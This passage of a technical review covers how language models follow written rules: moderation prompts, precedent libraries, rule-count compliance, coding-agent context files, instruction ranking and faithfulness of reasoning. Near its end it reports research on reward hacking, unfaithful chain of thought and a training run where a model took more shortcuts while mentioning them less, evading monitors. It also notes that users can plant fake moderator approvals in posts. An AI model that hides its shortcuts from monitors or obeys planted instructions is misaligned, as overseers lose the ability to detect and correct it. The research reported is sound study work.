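Many of the rules concern matters such as spam, copyright and impersonation, while the researchers had chosen these posts to cover nine other kinds of harm, so this result doesn't show that half the policy was useless. A citation also doesn't prove that a rule influenced the verdict, because the models quoted the rules afterwards. A site could still use such a count to find rules worth reviewing. If a model never cites a rule on posts that clearly break it, the rule may be badly worded.

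The citations are most informative when models disagree. One post suggested that punching Nazis should be as American as baseball. Gemma 4 called it a threat and cited the rule against glorifying violence, while Qwen 3.5 called it safe and cited the rule that allows provocative political opinions. Both models quoted the policy accurately, but the policy doesn't make clear which rule should prevail.

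People found these cases difficult too. When two of the researchers independently chose the better verdict in each disagreement, they agreed only slightly more often than they would have by chance. Somebody at the site could settle such a question by adding a sentence on which rule takes priority, but a better model can't settle it.

### What an expert's policy adds

People may not need to supply a policy if a model can write a good one itself. In *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a system that starts from a one-sentence definition, of harassment for example. It searches the web for guidance, turns what it finds into rules, removes duplicates and sorts the rest into sections. It then looks for gaps and searches again.

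They first tested the drafts on public examples of five kinds of harmful text, using two small language models as moderators. For one model, the average F1 was 75.2% with only the one-sentence definition, 79.2% with the drafted policy, and 70.7% with six labelled examples.

The second test used a collection of advertisements and a detailed policy that experts had written for them. Wu and colleagues replaced one section of this policy at a time. The table gives the F1 for each kind of forbidden advertisement.

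| | No section | One-sentence definition | Drafted by the system | Written by experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation | 71.4% | 70.1% | 72.7% | 74.0% |
| Exploitative content | 79.3% | 83.9% | 90.8% | 92.0% |
| Offensive content | 71.4% | 67.9% | 78.6% | 89.3% |
| Financial claims | 50.0% | 55.3% | 59.7% | 83.3% |

The experts' rules were best in every row, but on exploitative content the system's draft was nearly as good. The experts made the greatest difference on financial claims, where the policy depends on the organisation's own requirements for wording and disclaimers, which web searches can't find if they are unpublished. Similarly, a model could draft most of the volunteer's policy against insults, but she would have to tell it which local feuds her readers are tired of.

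### Objections to moderating by prompt

Researchers call the practice of giving a policy to a language model "policy as prompt". In *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) object to relying on it alone. Their short argument includes no experiment of its own and concerns how communities govern themselves as much as how accurate the models are.

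Their technical objection is that a prompt doesn't guarantee the model will follow the site's policy. The policy is one layer in a stack of instructions, where those of the company that made the model come first, and the model may ignore a rule that conflicts with a higher layer. Users may also trick the model by hiding instructions in their posts. When Majumdar and colleagues included past examples in the prompt, Google's safeguards blocked up to 11.4% of the posts that Bluesky had labelled from reaching Gemini 3.5. A site can't override such a block by rewriting its policy.

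Neumann and colleagues are more concerned about what happens to the moderators. Volunteers write their own guidelines, discuss difficult cases and revise the guidelines as their community changes. If a model takes over the daily decisions, they may lose the experience they need to revise the guidelines well. They might also start wording their rules to suit a particular model rather than their readers, and would then have to reword them when the model changes. Some moderators may keep the prompt secret to make it harder to evade, and their readers would no longer know the rules.

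People should be able to appeal a removal, and a language model cannot take responsibility for its decision. Neumann and colleagues conclude that models should only assist human moderators. They also recommend testing how much the wording of the prompt changes the verdicts, and telling communities how the system works.

Some of these objections apply to any automatic moderation. A keyword filter can't be held accountable for its decisions either, and a conventional classifier is harder to inspect than a prompt. Wang and colleagues note that Reddit's AutoMod, which removes posts that match written patterns, already leaves much of the power to the few moderators with the technical knowledge to write them. If the moderators publish their prompt, more of the community could take part in writing the rules. The worry that moderators will lose experience is harder to answer, because a filter that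 saves them work also reduces their contact with difficult cases.

### Precedents that people can edit

Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CaseLaw*, propose leaving the policy out of the prompt and storing it in a library of decided cases. Their system, developed at the Chinese social-media company Xiaohongshu, decides about a new post in four steps:

1. A language model called NoteCap writes a structured summary of the post. It copies the phrases that might matter and adds the main claim, the topic and the style of expression, such as a complaint.
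2. A second network turns this summary into a list of numbers.
3. The program finds the 16 cases in the library whose numbers are most similar.
4. Each of these cases votes for its own label, provided it is similar enough to the new post. The label with the most votes wins. If no case is similar enough, the post goes to a person.

The threshold for "similar enough" differs from case to case. It is higher for a case that is harmful only by implication, so that posts that merely resemble it aren't judged harmful.

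Suppose the volunteer had such a library and a reader wrote, "He called you an idiot and he owes you an apology." The table shows four earlier comments, with invented numbers.

| Earlier comment | Label | Similarity | Threshold | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "She called you a liar, which was unfair" | Keep | 0.91 | 0.85 | Keep |
| "Don't let him call you stupid" | Keep | 0.88 | 0.80 | Keep |
| "You're an idiot and you owe us an apology" | Remove | 0.86 | 0.90 | None |
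| "Say sorry, you idiot" | Remove | 0.82 | 0.80 | Remove |

The comment stays up by two votes to one. If the volunteer later decided to remove quoted insults as well, she could change the first two labels without training anything or rewording a prompt, and the comment would be removed by three votes to none.

Lu and colleagues tested this on 50,000 posts about conflict between men and women, which 20 professional moderators had sorted into four levels of risk. The researchers then added four exemptions to the policy, such as one for factual remarks about a single person that don't generalise to all men or all women. This changed the correct label for 10,000 posts. The table gives precision and recall, averaged over the four levels.

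| | Original policy | Revised policy |
|---|---|---|
| Policy in the prompt, no examples | 49.8% / 49.8% | 45.9% / 46.1% |
| Network trained on labelled posts | 77.2% / 76.6% | 65.1% / 65.6% |
| CaseLaw | 84.6% / 83.9% | 82.9% / 82.8% |

CaseLaw's performance hardly fell after the change, partly because the cases affected by the exemptions had been relabeled in its library of 40,000. If the changes were spread evenly, about 8,000 cases received new labels. On a real site, moderators would have to search for these cases and check them by hand, whereas adding four exemptions to a prompt takes a few sentences. The policy prompt did badly under both versions, but the model applying it was fairly small, and Gemini 3.5 or GPT-5.6 might have narrowed the gap.

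These results seem to contradict those from Bluesky, where the most similar precedents did worst. This may be because the two tests define similarity differently. When Lu and colleagues compared the raw posts instead of NoteCap's summaries, precision and recall fell from 85–88% to 65–69%. Two posts can share a subject and most of their words and still deserve opposite verdicts. CaseLaw also only counts the votes, while the models in the Bluesky test were given the examples and made the decisions themselves.

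A precedent library needs to be large, balanced and varied. F1 fell from 83.8% to 64.0% when the library had 1,000 cases instead of 40,000, to 69.3% when the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest, and to 69.5% when three-quarters of the cases were near-duplicates. Near-duplicates all add votes for the same label, much like the identical labelling functions that caused problems for Snorkel. A platform with professional moderators can maintain a large and balanced library, but the volunteer probably can't maintain one.

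With a library, moderators can look up exactly which earlier decisions produced a verdict. Each case also includes a written reason, but these reasons don't affect the vote. The similarity between posts decides the vote, and a neural network calculates that similarity in a way nobody can read. A moderator who corrects a wrong precedent would have to rerun other posts to find out which verdicts had changed.

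## Standing instructions and large rule sets, from 2025

A moderation prompt applies one policy to one kind of decision. Many systems also have standing instructions, which apply to every task. A shop's chatbot follows the same rules with every customer. A coding agent, which uses a language model to write and change software, reads the same instructions before every job. People keep adding to these instructions, so they can grow to dozens or hundreds of rules by several authors. Most of the rules are then irrelevant to the current task. The model has to find the relevant ones, combine them, identify exceptions and choose which author's rule to follow when two conflict.

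### Three rules and a kettle

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RuleWeaver*, give the example of a refund policy, which comes down to three rules:

1. Customers can get a refund within seven days.
2. Opened items don't qualify.
3. Faulty items still qualify.

Suppose a customer wants to return a kettle.

| Kettle | Days since purchase | Refund? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unopened | 5 | Yes | Rule 1 applies |
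| Opened, works | 5 | No | Rule 2 overrides rule 1 |
| Opened, faulty | 5 | Yes | Rule 3 overrides rule 2 |
| Opened, faulty | 10 | Unclear | Rule 3 may or may not override the time limit |

The policy doesn't state which rule overrides which, but most people would work out the first three answers without noticing the gap. A model that stopped at rule 2 would wrongly refuse the third customer. Careful reading can't settle the fourth case, because the shop hasn't decided it.

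Suppose the customer with the opened, working kettle writes, "Make an exception for me, and answer in Polish." The chatbot should refuse the refund, because the shop set the rule and the customer can't waive it. It should answer in Polish unless the shop requires another language. The customer could also get the refund by saying the kettle is faulty. That would be a factual claim rather than an instruction, and the chatbot may have no way to check it.

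### How compliance falls as rules accumulate

In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) had five models write short essays while following between 10 and 160 rules at once. Five rules were always included and covered things such as the number of paragraphs and the closing sentence. The rest required or banned particular words. A program checked every rule, and the table gives the percentage of essays that broke none.

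| | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

With 120 rules or more, no essay followed them all.

Some of this decline is expected, because each extra rule is another chance to fail. Sonnet 5's score with ten rules matches that of a model that follows each rule 99.4% of the time, independently of the others. Such a model would score 77% with 40 rules, but Sonnet 5 scored 24%, so adding rules also made it less reliable on each one. The rules may also have interfered with each other, since all the required words had to fit within one word limit.

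Eliav found no format that worked best for every model, whether a bulleted list, plain text, prose or a table. Compliance depended more on whether the rules were in the user's message or in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation, but the better location varied by model. Moving 160 rules to the user's message raised Haiku's compliance by 6.6 percentage points and lowered Gemini's by 8.7.

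*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews similar tests. In one from 2025, models had to include up to 500 given words in a business report, and even the best included only 68% of them. When the list was long, the models' errors were mostly omissions. In another test, repeating the instructions at the end of the prompt often restored compliance to between 90% and 100%. Kutomanov also gives a reason to be careful about having one model check another. When answers had to satisfy ten instructions, a model acting as judge passed 66% of the answers, but a program that checked each instruction passed only 21%.

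These tests are hard because every rule applies to every answer. A shop's chatbot with 80 rules may need only three for a given customer, but it has to work out which three apply.

### Finding and combining the right rules

*RuleArena* (Zhou, Hua and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 95 real rules from an airline's baggage fees, American income tax, and the agreement that governs player transactions in the NBA, the American basketball league. Across 816 problems, the models had to work out a total fare, a tax bill or whether a proposed deal was allowed. The prompt contained the rules and could run to 20,000 tokens.

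The strongest model at the time, OpenAI's o1-preview, used 89% of the relevant rules on the easiest baggage problems and correctly applied 97% of the rules it used. But it got only 54% of the totals right, because one missed fee makes a total wrong. On the NBA problems, it used at most half of the relevant rules. Many of those rules are similar but apply in slightly different circumstances.

Models have since become much better at the tax problems. In 2024, Llama 3.1 70B solved at most 11 of the 300. In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) report that Gemma 4 31B, with less than half as many weights, solved 220. Haiku 5.5 solved 224 and GPT-6 Luna 261.

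Those scores include a correction, because the program that produced the official answers had itself missed an exception. One line of the tax form says to subtract one amount from another and enter zero if the result is zero or less. In one problem the subtraction gives −$1,090. The program kept the negative number and calculated a refund of $387, when the taxpayer owed $703. Xiao and Cai added the missing step, which changed 27 of the 300 answers. Each of the three models gained between 15 and 25 correct answers, mostly because they had followed the form where the program hadn't.

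The NBA problems are still difficult. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) divides the league's agreement into 195 short rules and selects about 21 for each problem by their relevance to the task. With these rules, DeepSeek-V4 solved 44.2% of the problems, more than when it received all 195. Selecting rules by similarity of wording worked less well. On problems with a single transaction, the best such method scored 55.7%, compared with 65.6% for selection by relevance.

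Yu and colleagues built a harder test of how well models find the rules that apply. They took 200 simple if-then rules from government reports, how-to guides, contracts and stories, and had a language model complicate each one over five rounds by adding conditions, exceptions and conflicts. The model then wrote 96 scenarios, each depending on five rules. Eleven models received each scenario with 200 rules and had to answer a question about it, citing the rules they used.

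On average, the models cited 65% of the rules they needed when all five came from the same kind of document, and 53% when the rules came from different kinds. GPT-5.5's answers had the best average score, 53.8 out of 100. The models did worst on rules with exceptions, applying 34.6% of them correctly, compared with 42.7% of rules that contained a conflict.

Finding the relevant rules among 200 was only part of the difficulty. MiniMax-M2.7 cited 59% of the relevant rules when they were among 200 and 85% when it was given only those rules, but even then its answers scored only 40.5. Of the answers that cited all five rules, 75% combined the steps incorrectly and 66% misapplied a rule. Scores also fell from 68 for scenarios with two dependent steps to 31 for those with four.

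Yu and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning modes where they could and set Gemini's to low, so the scores probably understate what the models can do. But on *DeonticBench* (2026), a collection of 6,232 problems on tax, baggage, immigration and housing rules, extra reasoning effort did not consistently help. The rules in RuleWeaver are also probably more complicated than most rules people write, since a model was used to add complexity.

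Another approach uses a rule engine to combine the rules. In *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 translate each policy once into a logic program. For each question, a smaller model extracted the facts and the engine worked out the answer. The logic suits exceptions because a general rule can hold by default until a fact triggers an exception. For example, the program can assume that a kettle works unless someone mentions that it is faulty.

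On the baggage problems, four open models scored between 61% and 100% this way, compared with at most 38% with the rules in the prompt. But the prompted models' answers averaged only about 63 tokens, so they probably showed little working, and current models would do better. On the tax problems, all four models scored exactly 31% with the engine. They shared one translation of the rules, which probably caused most of the errors. The engine made no consistent difference to scores on a workplace conduct policy, where the hard part is judging what happened.

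Translating the baggage rules also revealed that they didn't specify which bag travelled free, so in 94 of 300 cases the airline's policy allowed two or three different totals. The researchers had to add a rule that the passenger pays the lowest total.

### Instruction files for coding agents

The most thoroughly tested standing instructions are context files, which developers write for coding agents. The common format is AGENTS.md, and more than 60,000 public software projects have such a file. It typically describes the project's structure, the commands that run its tests and the style its code should follow.

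In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether these files help. They turned past changes to 12 repositories (collections of a project's code) into 138 tasks, such as fixing a bug. They used four pairs of agent and model: Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, Codex with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder. Each pair attempted every task in three conditions: with no context file, with a file written by a model, and with the developers' own file. An attempt succeeded if the resulting code passed a set of tests.

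The researchers also compared the first two conditions on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, an older benchmark whose repositories had no context files. The p-value in the table is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the files had no effect. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

| Comparison | Average change in success | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-written file against none, SWE-bench Lite | −0.5% | 0.87 |
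| Machine-written file against none, 138 new tasks | −2% | 0.37 |
| Developers' file against none, 138 new tasks | +2.4% | 0.21 |
| Developers' file against machine-written file, 138 new tasks | Developers' file better | 0.038 |

Neither kind of file made a statistically significant difference compared with having none, though the developers' files did better than the machine-written ones. Machine-written files raised the cost of running the agents by 20% on the older tasks and 23% on the new ones. The developers' files raised it by up to 19%.

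The agents followed the instructions in the files, but this rarely changed whether they solved a task. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python software, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with less than 0.01 times when no file mentioned it. They also ran more tests and read more files, which accounts for much of the extra cost. Descriptions of the project's layout didn't help agents find the relevant code any sooner.

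Passing tests is a narrow measure of a context file's usefulness. A file that makes an agent follow the project's naming style may be worth having even if it never helps the agent fix a bug. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting context files to specific requirements that the agent couldn't learn from the rest of the project.

In the abstract of the paper's first version, Gloaguen and colleagues wrote that context files "generally reduce task success rates". Many summaries still repeat this claim, but the revised paper doesn't support it.

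Another study, *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found that the files save time. The researchers ran Codex on 124 small changes from 10 repositories, with and without the developers' file. With the file, the median time fell by 28.64%, from 99 to 70 seconds, and the median number of tokens the agent wrote fell by 16.58%. The median for all tokens, including those it read, hardly changed. The researchers inspected 50 results for obvious failures but didn't otherwise test whether the code was correct. They also chose only changes of up to 100 lines, and files that described the project's structure and conventions, which may be part of the reason the two studies' findings on cost differ.

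Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran Claude Code and Codex 288 times on 17 tasks and found that context files had no measurable effect on correctness. The study could rule out only effects larger than about 10 to 15 percentage points. When the agents failed, it was mostly because they had designed the code or connected its parts badly, which no description of the project would have fixed. The tasks on the border between success and failure differed between the two agents, which could explain why studies of different agents disagree.

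Checking an important rule outside the model works better than stating it. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites a system that turns the rules in AGENTS.md into automatic checks. Compliance was 88.3% with the checks and 67.0% with the same rules only in the prompt. The paper also cites a study of projects that kept their rules on AI contributions in a separate file. Without a reminder, agents opened that file in only 12 of 347 runs, so a rule may fail because the model never reads it.

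All these files were for software projects, and their human authors were developers, who can test whether an instruction helps and know what an agent could find out for itself. The results therefore don't show how well non-experts would write standing instructions. But a model can probably follow a non-expert's instructions without doing better work, too, because this depends more on the model than on who wrote the file. If the volunteer tells her filter to explain the context of every comment before judging it, the filter may do so, cost more to run and still make the same mistakes.

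### Whose instructions come first

Developers train models to rank instructions by their source, so that a customer can't overrule a shop's instructions. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) gives the usual order as the system prompt, the user, and then the output of tools, such as the text of a web page the model has opened. The model company's own rules, such as the Model Spec, come before all of these.

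A user can therefore change whatever the higher levels leave open. This usually includes the task, the language, the length and tone of the answer, and any default that the developer hasn't fixed. The volunteer ranks high in her own filter because she writes its system prompt. If a reader adds "moderators have approved this comment" to a comment, the filter should treat that as part of the text it is judging. When the volunteer uses a shop's chatbot, she has less authority than the shop. She also may not be able to see the system prompt, so if the chatbot refuses her request, she can't tell whether the shop has forbidden it or the model has misread a rule.

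Models don't always follow the ranking of instruction sources. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* cites evidence that they can give more weight to claims of authority or expertise than to an instruction's formal rank. Recent models do fairly well on *IH-Benchmark* (2026), which tests them on conflicts between ranked sources. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had perfect scores, and Opus 4.7 scored between 91 and 100 depending on the test. GPT-5.4 scored between 83 and 100 at its low reasoning setting and between 89 and 100 at medium.

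Even a perfect ranking only resolves conflicts between sources of different rank. It can't determine whether the owner of a faulty kettle gets a refund on day ten, because all three rules come from the shop. Similarly, if two developers add contradictory lines to the same context file, the lines have equal rank, and the agent has to guess until someone edits the file.

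## Whether a model's reasoning follows the rules it is given, from 2023

Many recent language models write a chain of thought before they answer, so someone who gives a model a rule can check whether the rule appears there. Suppose the volunteer's filter keeps "Calling the mayor an idiot won't mend the road" and writes that her policy allows comments that quote an insult. It may have followed her rule, or it may keep almost any complaint about roads and mention the policy only because an explanation is supposed to mention one.

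### Obeying, citing and depending on a rule

Three different claims are easy to confuse here:

- The output obeys the rule. The filter kept a comment that the policy says to keep.
- The written reasoning cites the rule.
- The rule caused the output. Under a different rule, the filter would have reached a different verdict.

One run is enough to check whether the filter obeyed and cited the rule. To check whether the rule caused the verdict, someone has to change the rule, rerun the filter on the same comment and see whether the verdict changes. In an invented example, the volunteer does this with 100 comments that quote an insult.

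| What the policy says about quoted insults | Comments kept | Kept comments whose reasoning cites the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Keep them | 90 | 90 |
| Nothing | 70 | – |
| Remove them | 65 | 0 |

Under her real policy, the filter follows the rule about quotations 90 times and cites it each time. But it still keeps 70 comments when the policy doesn't mention quotations, so the rule accounts for only about 20 of its decisions. When she reverses the rule, the filter fails to follow the reversed version 65 times.

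A model's verdicts can vary between identical runs, so she would have to repeat each run of this test to know how many changes to expect by chance. The test also misses a rule's effect when another rule is enough to produce the same verdict. If her policy also said to keep criticism of politicians, she could delete either rule and the comment about the mayor would stay up.

Researchers call a model's written reasoning faithful if it reports what actually influenced the answer. Anthropic says on its alignment blog that it treats models' reasoning cautiously when investigating misbehaviour, and that it also looks at how the behaviour changes when it alters the situation slightly.

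### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Most tests of faithfulness add a hint to the question instead of changing a rule. The researcher asks the model a question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and the researcher checks whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises the early results. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models clues, such as an answer attributed to an expert, and found that the clues changed the models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. Lanham and colleagues tested whether the answers depended on the reasoning by cutting it short or inserting mistakes into it. If an answer stays the same despite an inserted mistake, the model probably wasn't relying on the reasoning. The answers depended on the reasoning much more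 in some tasks than in others.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two models trained to reason at length. When a hint had changed the answer, the reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so the length of an explanation does not show that it is honest.

Young repeated this test on 12 models whose weights are public. Their disclosed sizes ranged from 7 billion to 685 billion weights. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, such as a user suggesting an answer. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about 29% of the runs with a hint. The share of these changed runs in which the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.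 A model's training method predicted this share better than its size did.

Whether a model has acknowledged a hint is partly a matter of interpretation. Young had previously judged the same 10,276 runs in three ways and got overall acknowledgement rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but a gap of 50 points is too large to be explained by the choice of judging method.

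A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. Many users see only the answer, so they would usually not find out what had changed it.

These results apply only indirectly to rules, because people ask a model to use rules, but not hints. Hint tests show that a model's reasoning can omit something that influenced its answer, but they don't measure how often a model cites a rule that made no difference. Young describes a more directly relevant finding by Cornish and Rogers, who gave DeepSeek-R1 hints for logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. A rule that helped a model reach the right verdict might also go unmentioned, so the rules that models never cited in the Bluesky test may still have affected their decisions.

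### Definitions that changed the explanations

An audit of how models judge slurs examined both their verdicts and their explanations. Members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur used against them by saying it with pride or affection. A filter that checks only for the word will remove posts that do this, much as the volunteer's filter might remove quoted insults.

*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) used 300 English posts, 100 for each of three slurs, which target Black people, gay people and women. At least five members of the targeted group judged whether each post used the slur in a reclaimed or a derogatory way, assuming its author belonged to that group. The researchers compared the majority label with the outputs of eight models and of Perspective API, an older moderation tool that is due to shut down.

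Four of the models were general-purpose: GPT-4o and small versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat (7 to 9 billion weights). The other four were built for moderation: OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard. All eight are old or small by the standards of late 2026.

The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

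Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. If two judges agree on 60% of posts and chance alone would produce 50%, kappa is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. The systems in the audit scored between −0.10 and 0.30, so some did worse than chance. About 59% of the posts used the slur in a reclaimed way, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation did better, and only with a longer prompt that defined the terms.

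Nearly every system had a negative kappa on the slur against Black people. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post in the collection, although its developers had designed it mainly to check requests to chatbots. The researchers also had to count any warning of harm from WildGuard or Llama Guard 3 as "derogatory", which isn't quite what the warning means.

The longer prompt described reclaimed use as expressing pride, camaraderie or group identity, and derogatory use as expressing a low opinion. It raised F1 for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation and Gemma 2, but lowered it for Llama 3 and WildChat. F1 did not change for Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, because the test gave them no definitions.

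ShieldGemma takes a written policy, so Chance and Chang added a sentence to the policy saying that reclaimed language is not a violation. ShieldGemma's F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64. However, the average probability of a violation fell by 0.06 for derogatory posts as well as by 0.13 for reclaimed ones, so the gap between them widened by only 0.07. ShieldGemma had mostly become more lenient, which raised its F1 because it had been too strict, but it would also let more abuse through.

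The definitions had a much more uniform effect on the explanations. With the short prompt, models pointed to features of the post, such as emoji, hashtags or an affectionate tone. With the longer one, all the main words of the definitions became characteristic of the explanations, and the differences between the three slurs largely disappeared. Models also used the vocabulary of reclaiming to justify verdicts of "derogatory". "Reclamatory", which appeared only in the longer prompt, became the most characteristic term in explanations for judging uses of the racial slur derogatory.

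An explanation that repeats a definition is poor evidence that the definition improved the decision, because Llama 3 and WildChat received the same definitions and their verdicts got worse. Repeating the definition isn't necessarily a fault, since a model that decides a post is not reclaimed might reasonably say so in the definition's words. If the volunteer adds a careful definition of quoting to her prompt, her filter will probably start using her words immediately, whether or not it makes fewer mistakes.

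The audit can't show exactly how much the definitions changed the verdicts. Unlike the short prompt, the longer one also included an instruction to assume that the author belonged to the group, as the human judges had, so some of the improvement may come from that assumption. Chance and Chang tried only one longer prompt, and current models might use the same definitions better.

### Instructions about the reasoning itself

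A user who distrusts a model's reasoning might ask the model to number its steps or to reason in a language the user can read. Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026), in *The First Few Tokens Matter*, gave models eight instructions about their chains of thought. Some specified a style, such as Spanish or capital letters. Others required the model to add something, such as a number before each sentence, or to leave something out, such as a particular word. The table gives average compliance when the models received only the instruction.

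| Model | Average compliance |
|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 2.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 50.0% |

Earlier research had found that models readily follow the same sort of instruction in their final answers.

Much of the difficulty comes from the opening words. OLMo and Qwen begin their reasoning with "Okay" almost every time. An instruction to write in capitals, for example, makes a suitable opening more likely, but its probability stayed below 0.25% on the tasks where the researchers could measure it. After the usual opening, the model tends to continue as it usually does. When the researchers changed how the reasoning began, compliance rose substantially for instructions about style and additions, but less consistently for instructions to leave something out. The low scores therefore partly reflect how the models almost always begin, and may understate how much control a model has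 later on.

The volunteer can specify the form of her filter's verdicts, but she can't count on models like OLMo and Qwen to follow instructions about the form of their reasoning. The test covered only form, so it doesn't show whether a model would follow an instruction about the substance of its reasoning, such as "check for a quotation before you decide".

A model's poor control over its reasoning may help someone watching for misbehaviour, because a model that struggles to change its reasoning on request might also struggle to disguise it. In *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, researchers used GPT-4o to look for attempts to cheat by a reasoning model during its training on programming tasks. GPT-4o caught far more when it could read the chain of thought than when it saw only the model's actions and outputs. Reasoning that only partly explains a model's behaviour can still be useful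 for monitoring if it reveals cheating often enough.

Van Deventer and colleagues warn against being too reassured by low scores, because a model could omit or invent a reason in the middle of its text without changing how it begins. They also compared 12 models and found that better control did not always go with less informative reasoning. On one test, models good at adding things or changing style had more informative reasoning, while models good at leaving things out had less informative reasoning. The comparison included too few models to settle how control and informativeness are related.

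Models also vary widely in how much control they have over their reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro shows more control than any current model, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the test for it did not yet exist.

### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Training can also accidentally make reasoning less informative. Models in training sometimes find shortcuts that earn a good score without doing the task as intended. For example, a program meant to fix faulty code might recognise the tests and return the expected answers. Developers penalise such shortcuts, but *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case at Google in which the penalty also affected what the model wrote in its chain of thought.

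Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives measurements from a small training run that was not part of any released model. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

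If the 26% means that the model took 26% more shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of which its reasoning didn't mention, there were 126 at the end, 46 of which it didn't mention. Anyone judging the run by the model's reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the penalty is the most likely cause.

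Google gives the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from the grader for a similar reason. If a developer rewarded reasoning that cites a policy, a model could earn the reward by citing the policy without using it.

### Letting a rule engine draw the conclusions

A rule engine, like the one Nair and colleagues used for written policies, avoids this problem. Its steps are a faithful record because they are the calculation that produced the answer. CORGI, the assistant that asked its users for missing rules, used a hand-built parser, but language models can translate a much wider range of sentences into logic.

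*ABDA-NL* (Bowers, Caminada and colleagues, 2026) presents a web-based tool for exploring arguments in this way. Its main example is *Popov v. Hayashi*, an American legal case in which two men claimed the same baseball. The tool represents the case with 19 facts, 20 assumptions and 38 rules. Some rules hold without exception, while others hold only "normally". One rule of the second kind is that if Popov testified that he had full control of the ball when he was attacked, then normally he had full control. Another is that if inconsistent testimony is unreliable, and Popov's testimony was inconsistent, then normally the rule about his testimony doesn't apply.

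The engine chains these rules into arguments and works out which arguments attack which. An argument can attack another by reaching the opposite conclusion or by establishing an exception to a rule the other uses. The engine accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects the arguments that the accepted ones defeat, and repeats these steps until nothing changes. If nothing successfully attacks the argument for the exception, the engine accepts it and rejects the argument from Popov's testimony. If two arguments attack each other and nothing breaks the tie, both remain undecided.

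A user can add a rule without knowing the formal notation:

1. The user describes the rule in plain English.
2. A language model proposes a formal version. It specifies the conditions, the conclusion, the rule's priority and whether the rule allows exceptions, and it writes a short description of any new term.
3. An ordinary program checks the form of the proposal. If the rule refers to something that doesn't exist, for example, the program tells the language model what was wrong and asks again. It gives up after three failed attempts.
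4. A language model reviews the surviving proposal and may warn that it doesn't match the request. These warnings are only advice and can't block the rule.
5. The user sees the proposal both as a sentence and in formal notation, and can refine, cancel or approve it.
6. After approval, the engine recalculates every conclusion and the tool highlights those that changed.

The conclusions are certain to follow from the facts and rules on the screen. This also makes it easy to test what a conclusion depends on by suspending an assumption or any rule that allows exceptions. The tool shows which conclusions would change before the user commits to the suspension. With a prompted language model, the user would need many runs to get a rough answer to the same question.

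Bowers and colleagues add a language model to the public version of the tool only after it passes every case in a test set on every run. They report no study of how well people use the tool, so it is unclear how often a lawyer or an ordinary user would notice a bad proposal.

### Where a mistranslation gets through

Suppose the volunteer used ABDA-NL to work out her moderation policy. The policy already contains the rule "if a comment contains an insult, then normally remove it", and she asks to add "keep comments that quote an insult". A language model could propose any of the rules in the table, and all of them would pass the check on their form. The table also shows what the engine would conclude about "Calling the mayor an idiot won't mend the road" if the proposed rule had the same priority as the existing one.

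| Proposed rule | Conclusion about removing the comment |
|---|---|
| If a comment quotes an insult, then normally the rule about insults doesn't apply | Rejected, so the comment stays |
| If a comment quotes an insult, then normally don't remove it | Undecided, because the two rules contradict each other |
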